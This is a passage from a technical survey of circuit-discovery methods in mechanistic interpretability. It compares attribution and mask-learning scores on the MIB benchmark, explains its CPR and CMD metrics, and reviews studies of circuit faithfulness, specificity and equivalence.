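Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, try to prevent the problem during training. Their method, DiscoGP, learns masks for both weights and edges, and adds a penalty if the model can still do the task without the circuit. This encourages masks that include backup units. It also makes the usual removal test less informative, because training has optimised the circuit to pass it. The mask could avoid the penalty by including a few edges that the model needs for every task, such as those from the token embeddings.

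The same concern applies to removal tests of circuits found by scoring. When Makou and colleagues removed each of their 75 circuits from the model, accuracy on the copying task fell to zero for 69 of them and to less than 0.5% for the rest. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, removes its edges, and runs EAP-IG again on what remains. In all four models, the second search found almost nothing that could do the task. This rules out a complete second circuit that shares no edges with the first, but not one that shares a few essential edges.

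A more independent check is to change the replacement values after choosing the circuit. Pomerants and colleagues tested their protein circuits with counterfactuals that were not used in the ranking, and the circuits stayed about as faithful. A mask fitted only to one kind of corruption should do worse on this test.

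## How the criteria compare in tests

Researchers usually test a new score on the models and tasks they developed it for, which makes published results hard to compare. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which fixes the models, the prompts and the way of measuring a circuit. Researchers have reported MIB results for most recent scoring methods, but in several 2026 studies they question whether the right circuits do best on its measures.

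### What MIB measures

MIB's circuit track has four tasks: IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and ARC, a set of grade-school science questions with an easy and a hard part. The four models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark tests a model only on tasks where the model answers at least 75% of the prompts correctly, which leaves twelve combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction separately. Llama qualifies for every task, while GPT-2 small qualifies only for IOI.

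MIB pairs each prompt with a fixed counterfactual prompt. The metric is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would be correct for the counterfactual prompt. To test a circuit, MIB replaces all activations outside it with those from the counterfactual prompt. The leaderboard uses a private test set, which for IOI contains names and objects that are not in the public data.

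#### One size scale for different units

A circuit of 20 heads and a circuit of 20 edges are not the same size. Arad and colleagues describe how MIB puts them on one scale, the weighted edge count:

size = sum over edges u → v in the circuit of (coordinates of u kept) / (all coordinates of u)

Dividing by the number of edges in the model turns this into a percentage. Keeping a whole node counts as keeping all its outgoing edges. If a component has 200 outgoing edges and 768 output coordinates, keeping one edge costs 1, keeping the whole component costs 200, and keeping 192 of its coordinates costs 50. (MIB calls any coordinate of a hidden vector a neuron.)

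Including all of an early component's outgoing edges adds far more to a circuit's edge count than doing the same for a late one. A first-layer head in GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, which go to the queries, keys and values of 132 later heads, 12 MLP blocks and the final output. This is about 1.3% of all edges in the model, so a circuit with 1% of the edges cannot include all the outgoing edges of even one first-layer head. A last-layer head has only two outgoing edges.

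#### CPR and CMD

Faithfulness depends on circuit size, so MIB measures it at a series of sizes from 0.1% of the model upwards and summarises the resulting curve with two metrics. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and values above 1 are possible. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises faithfulness above 1 as well as below it, and its best possible value is 0.

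Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the units that help a model do a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including what it does badly. The two metrics can rank methods differently. For example, one method's circuits might have a faithfulness of 0 up to 0.5% of the model and 1 from 1% onwards. Another method's circuits might stay at 0 until 10%, reach 1.5 at 20% and 50%, and return to 1 for the whole model. The first method would have a CPR of 0.99 and a CMD of about 0.01. The second would have a CPR of 1.15 and a CMD of about 0.4, so it would score higher on CPR although it found nothing useful below 10%.

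CPR and CMD are both areas computed on a linear scale of circuit size, so circuits that contain between 50% and 100% of the model get half the weight in each score. For example, the faithfulness of a random order stays near 0 up to 50% and then rises to 1. This gives a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75 without any knowledge of the task.

### The first results

The table averages the scores that Arad and colleagues list for MIB's baseline methods, with addition and subtraction counted as one task. EAP appears twice, once with replacement values from the counterfactual and once with means. The last column is for a small model from InterpBench, a collection of transformers trained to compute their answers through known circuits. Its scores measure how well each method distinguishes the edges of the known circuit from the model's other edges.

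| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 1.30 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP, mean values | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Random order | not listed | 0.72 | 0.44 |

EAP-IG on inputs has the best average on both of MIB's measures, but its lead over plain EAP on CMD depends on IOI in Qwen2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.02 and EAP scored 0.15. Without that case, EAP would be slightly ahead. EAP-IG's lead on CPR is much larger and holds for every model and task, so averaging gradients seems most useful for separating helpful edges from harmful ones.

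Exact edge patching did not consistently beat its approximations. Mueller and colleagues had enough compute to run it only on the smaller models. On IOI, its CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen2.5, and its CPR was well above EAP-IG's in GPT-2 small (2.30 against 1.85) but below it in Qwen2.5 (1.21 against 1.63). On the colour questions in Qwen2.5, its CPR was also lower than EAP-IG's (0.85 against 1.16). Approximation error can't explain these failures, and a more likely reason is that exact patching is exact only for one edge at a time, while the benchmark removes most of the model's edges together.

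#### Scoring whole nodes

Node scores did worse than edge scores on most tasks. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the node version of EAP-IG had a CPR of 0.76, less than half the edge version's 1.85. On both parts of ARC in Llama, it scored 0.26, about the same as a random order. Arora and colleagues list an average CMD of 0.41 for the node version on the Llama tasks, compared with 0.10 for the edge version. Part of this gap is probably because selecting a node includes all of its outgoing edges.

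The multiple-choice questions are an exception. The node version reached a CPR of 1.87 on them in Llama, compared with 1.05 for the edge version, and was also slightly ahead in Gemma.

#### Scoring by similarity

Each component takes as input a sum of vectors from earlier components. Information flow routes, a method by Ferrando and Voita, scores an edge by how close its vector is to that sum. The scores of all the edges into a node add up to 1. The method needs only one forward pass and uses no interventions, gradients or counterfactual inputs.

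On MIB it mostly did worse than attribution methods. In *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried including it in a combined score but dropped it because its results were clearly weaker than EAP-IG's. The weakness makes sense, because a vector can make up most of a component's input without helping the model choose between "Mary" and "John". Activation scores have the same problem.

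### Combining methods in the 2025 shared task

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track of the 2025 competition based on MIB. Mondorf and colleagues asked whether several scores together are better than any one of them. They tested three combinations:

- The parallel version averages each edge's scores from EAP and the two kinds of EAP-IG. All three estimate the effect of exact edge patching, so the researchers treat their scores as comparable. Taking the maximum or minimum instead of the mean worked less well.
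- The sequential version uses EAP-IG to give Edge Pruning, the mask-learning method, a better starting point. It ranks the absolute scores within each layer, converts the ranks to probabilities of keeping each edge, and then trains the mask for 1,000 steps. Gates have no sign, so the researchers restore one afterwards, either from the EAP-IG score or from the gradient of the metric with respect to the gate.
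- The hybrid version averages the sequential version's scores with the three in the parallel version.

The tests used IOI in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5, and the colour questions in Qwen2.5. The table gives averages on the private test set.

| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Parallel | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Sequential | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid | 1.83 | 0.03 |

The hybrid improved CPR by 15% but only matched EAP-IG on CMD. This may be partly because Mondorf and colleagues chose the mask-training settings that minimised CMD minus CPR. CPR varies much more than CMD, so it would have determined most of those choices. The CPR gain came mainly from GPT-2, where CPR rose from 1.89 to 2.43. On the colour questions it rose only from 1.15 to 1.19.

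Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges. Their method did well on IOI in GPT-2, with a CPR of 2.24, but scored only 0.35 on the same task in Qwen2.5. Exact edge patching also did better in GPT-2 than in Qwen2.5, so success on IOI in GPT-2, the field's standard example, is weak evidence that a method works elsewhere.

The third team, Nikankin and colleagues, changed how edges are selected and had some of the best CMD scores. Arad and colleagues suggest that dropping edges with inconsistent effects acts as regularisation, which makes the circuit behave more like the whole model. But on the colour questions in Llama, the method's CMD was 0.45, worse than EAP-IG's 0.14.

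(The organisers' table needs some care. Its EAP-IG scores for these tasks match the ones that Mondorf and colleagues report for the public test set, although the entries' scores come from the private set. The differences are small, but so are most differences in CMD.)

### Learned rankings in 2026

In September 2026, MAttr, a mask-learning method described in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), took first place on the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for second place. Most mask methods produce a circuit of one size and need retraining for another, while MAttr learns one ranking for all sizes.

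It gives each unit i a score s_i. At each training step, it draws a random circuit size k and computes the gates

z_i = σ(s_i + c)

where c is the number that makes the gates add up to k. With scores of 2, 0 and −1, the gates are about 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10 when k = 1, and 0.93, 0.65 and 0.41 when k = 2. Every gate rises with k, so the larger circuit always contains the smaller one. Training then adjusts the scores to improve the circuit's output at whatever size came up, with no separate penalty for size.

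#### What a CPR of 5.6 means

A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits' logit difference in favor of the right answer was 5.6 times the full model's. These circuits do the task very well but can't be close copies of the model. For MIB, the scores were trained to make this difference as large as possible, which CPR also rewards.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so a huge overshoot at one size can make up for failures at others. The linear size scale also gives little weight to small circuits. They therefore add compactness, which is how often the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one, averaged over a logarithmic size scale. On that scale, going from 1% to 2% of the model counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. Compactness gives no credit for overshooting, and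 on this measure MAttr's lead over integrated gradients was much smaller. It was ahead for some kinds of unit and slightly behind for others.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) retested MAttr's published node circuits on MIB's public data. The circuits' average CMD works out to about 0.92, worse than the roughly 0.75 expected from a random order. The paper attributes most of MAttr's CPR lead to overshooting. But MAttr's faithfulness rose earlier than that of the other methods tested, so MAttr does find small circuits that can do the task.

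#### Ranking heads by removing sets

The same researchers propose JuntaLearner, which repeatedly draws sets of heads and patches all the heads in each set at once with counterfactual activations. It then raises the probability of drawing heads from the sets with the largest effects. The sets start large and shrink during training. Large sets reveal effects that appear only when several heads are patched together, and small sets help separate the important heads from the rest.

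The method can also hold some later components at their clean values, so they can't compensate for the removal. This reversed the ranking of two groups of heads in the IOI circuit. Patching each group and letting everything else recompute gave an effect of 0.74 for the backup name movers and 0.14 for the name movers. Averaging over different choices of components to hold fixed gave 0.60 for the backup name movers and 1.16 for the name movers. During training, however, holding every eligible component fixed seemed to make the final rankings worse in GPT-2 and Llama, and in Qwen3 it helped on only one of three measures.

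On MIB, JuntaLearner's average CMD was about 0.24, far better than MAttr's. It isn't comparable with EAP-IG's 0.07, because EAP-IG chose edges instead of nodes.

### When the test matches the method

MIB tests every circuit with counterfactual activations, so the test matches how some methods score edges, but not methods that score them with means or zeros.

The results for EAP are what one would expect if this matters. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD (lower is better) of 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with the constants from optimal ablation. On the known circuit, where the test compares edges with the right answer and involves no ablation, counterfactual values did worst, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.78 for means and 0.77 for optimal constants. The large advantage of counterfactual values disappeared when the test didn't use them, though one small model can't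 show that means are better.

Another possible explanation is that counterfactual values identify the task's edges better in real language models because they isolate the difference between the two prompts. Researchers could separate the two explanations by scoring edges with each kind of replacement and testing every resulting circuit with all of them. If counterfactual scores did best only in the counterfactual test, the match between score and test would explain their lead.

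It also matters which part of the model is patched during training. MAttr patches everything outside the circuit, which is how researchers measure faithfulness. JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself, which tests whether the circuit is necessary. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two methods on five tasks in each of three models. MAttr's circuits were more faithful in eight of the 15 cases, while removing JuntaLearner's circuits harmed task performance more in 12. The researchers attribute these results to the different training objectives.

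#### Can faithfulness choose the worse circuit?

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness can be used to pick the better of two circuits. They started with previously identified circuits, including those for IOI and Greater-Than, and with ten InterpBench models. They then swapped some of each circuit's units for units outside it to produce many circuits of equal size but different quality.

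They then ranked each pair of circuits by faithfulness on 100 prompts and by behaviour on 100 new prompts. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence from the full model, and behaviour usually by the share of prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For the behaviour test, they always replaced the activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. For faithfulness, they also tried means and zeros.

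When both tests used the same kind of replacement, the circuit with worse behaviour scored higher on faithfulness in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs in the four language-model tasks. For circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a mask-learning method, the rate was 13.2% to 24.4%, depending on the method.

Changing the replacement could make the errors much more common. For Greater-Than, faithfulness measured with zeros as the replacement ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. In those pairs, the higher-ranked circuit scored an average of 25.5 percentage points lower on the behaviour test.

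Geng and colleagues blame context distortion, their term for the unusual inputs that units inside a circuit receive when everything outside it is replaced. Circuits that happen to work well with these inputs may score higher on faithfulness. As evidence, they report that restoring some of the full model's signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors. Because they selected those errors, this figure isn't an estimate for errors in general.

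The behaviour test isn't neutral either, because it also replaces everything outside the circuit. Some of the disagreement between zeros and resampling may arise only because the two interventions test different things. KL divergence can also disagree with a count of matching answers without either being wrong, because whether an answer changes depends on how close the decision was as well as on how much the probabilities moved. The lower error rates, from tests with matching replacements, are therefore the safer evidence against faithfulness. They are still high enough to matter when a researcher chooses between two circuits with similar scores.

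### Does a circuit belong to its task?

A circuit can be faithful because it contains parts of the model that every task needs. Li and Subramani tested for this on six tasks: IOI, addition, Boolean logic, colour questions and the two parts of ARC. In the table, consistency is the share of units in a single prompt's circuit that appear in the circuits for at least half of the task's prompts. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses without its own circuit than without another task's.

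| Units and score | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

With both RelP and EAP-IG, component circuits are more consistent and neuron circuits are more specific, so the kind of unit matters far more in these tests than the score does. RelP's component circuits are somewhat more specific than EAP-IG's. In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, so they did not match the consistency of component circuits.

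Some tasks differ from the averages. Zeroing the neuron circuit for IOI left the models' accuracy on IOI unchanged, so that circuit was neither consistent nor necessary. Addition, by contrast, seems to have components of its own. When Li and Subramani zeroed only the components in addition's circuit that were not in another task's, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

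Low specificity may reflect how the model works rather than a fault in the scores. Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks may do general work that all tasks depend on, such as storing knowledge, and that a single component may hold different features for different tasks. A model might also generalise well because it reuses the same operations. In each case, a shared component matters for the task, but finding it reveals little about how the model does that task in particular.

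#### The score can matter more than the task

Li and Subramani also compared the circuits using the Jaccard index. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average index of 0.23. For two different tasks, the circuits from EAP-IG had an index of 0.56. For circuits of equal size, this corresponds to sharing 37% of components in the first case and 72% in the second. Changing the score therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

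MLP blocks account for part of this, because EAP-IG selects far more of them than RelP does. On MIB's node tasks, Arora, Acharya and colleagues similarly found that MAttr's rankings differed from those of the weaker gradient methods for MLP blocks but not for attention heads. The stronger gradient methods, exact patching and other learned masks gave rankings closer to MAttr's.

But EAP-IG also ranks general-purpose heads highly when it ranks only heads. In Qwen3 1.7B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that its top heads for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.28, compared with 0.12 for exact patching. They used a measure called net, which is the damage that patching a circuit does to its own task minus the average damage it does to the other tasks. Damage is scaled so that patching every head counts as 1. If patching a circuit does 0.8 damage to its own task and an average of 0.1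 to the others, its net score is 0.7.

The next table gives their results for attention heads, averaged over the 15 combinations of task and model. "Removal" is how much removing the circuit damages performance on its own task. All three scores give more weight to small circuits and no credit for overshooting.

| Ranking | Removal | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
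| Exact patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching, absolute | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP, absolute | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, absolute | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

These results are nearly the opposite of MIB's first results. Exact patching of one head at a time did about as well as the best learned method, and plain EAP did better than EAP-IG on all three measures when both used signed scores. However, these results are for heads, while MIB's best results are for edges, and the two tests summarize the curve differently. JuntaLearner's tiny lead over exact patching means little, because the researchers chose its settings based on scores on these same tasks.

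Compute time could still be a reason to choose the learned method in large models. For the slowest task in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes and exact patching took 97 minutes. In the two smaller models, exact patching was faster.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Two methods may find different circuits for the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues studied this with a task that requires no knowledge of meaning. The model receives a sequence of random words, then the first few words again, and has to continue with the word that came next the first time. They made four versions of the task with words ranging from fairly rare to very common, and a control version with a natural mixture of frequencies. They ran ACDC three times on each version in five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

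The circuits for rarer words had more edges, and the circuits for different word frequencies shared only some of their edges. A researcher who compared only the edges might conclude that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

The functional tests didn't support this. Edges that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency also improved performance at the other frequencies. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between frequencies also showed that they were interchangeable. Even repeated runs at the same frequency gave different circuits that performed the same function.

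Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many equivalent circuits. When two routes are redundant, slightly different prompts can change which one ACDC keeps. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement showed the same pattern.

Tests that find no difference might be too weak to detect one. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for copying and recall, and the circuit tests detected the difference in those models. The tests could still miss very small differences, and they don't cover differences between token positions or between features within a component.

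One comparison in the same study is much less favourable to EAP-IG than MIB is. In the larger models, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. The researchers took the top-scoring edges without requiring them to connect, so this selection rule may explain much of the failure.

Given these results, the low overlap between EAP-IG and RelP (an index of 0.23) shows that the two scores select different components, but not whether those components belong to different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues compared circuits from one algorithm on variants of one task, so their finding of equivalence may not extend to circuits from two different scores. To find out, researchers could test whether the components unique to each circuit can replace those unique to the other, and whether activations remain interchangeable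 when they do.
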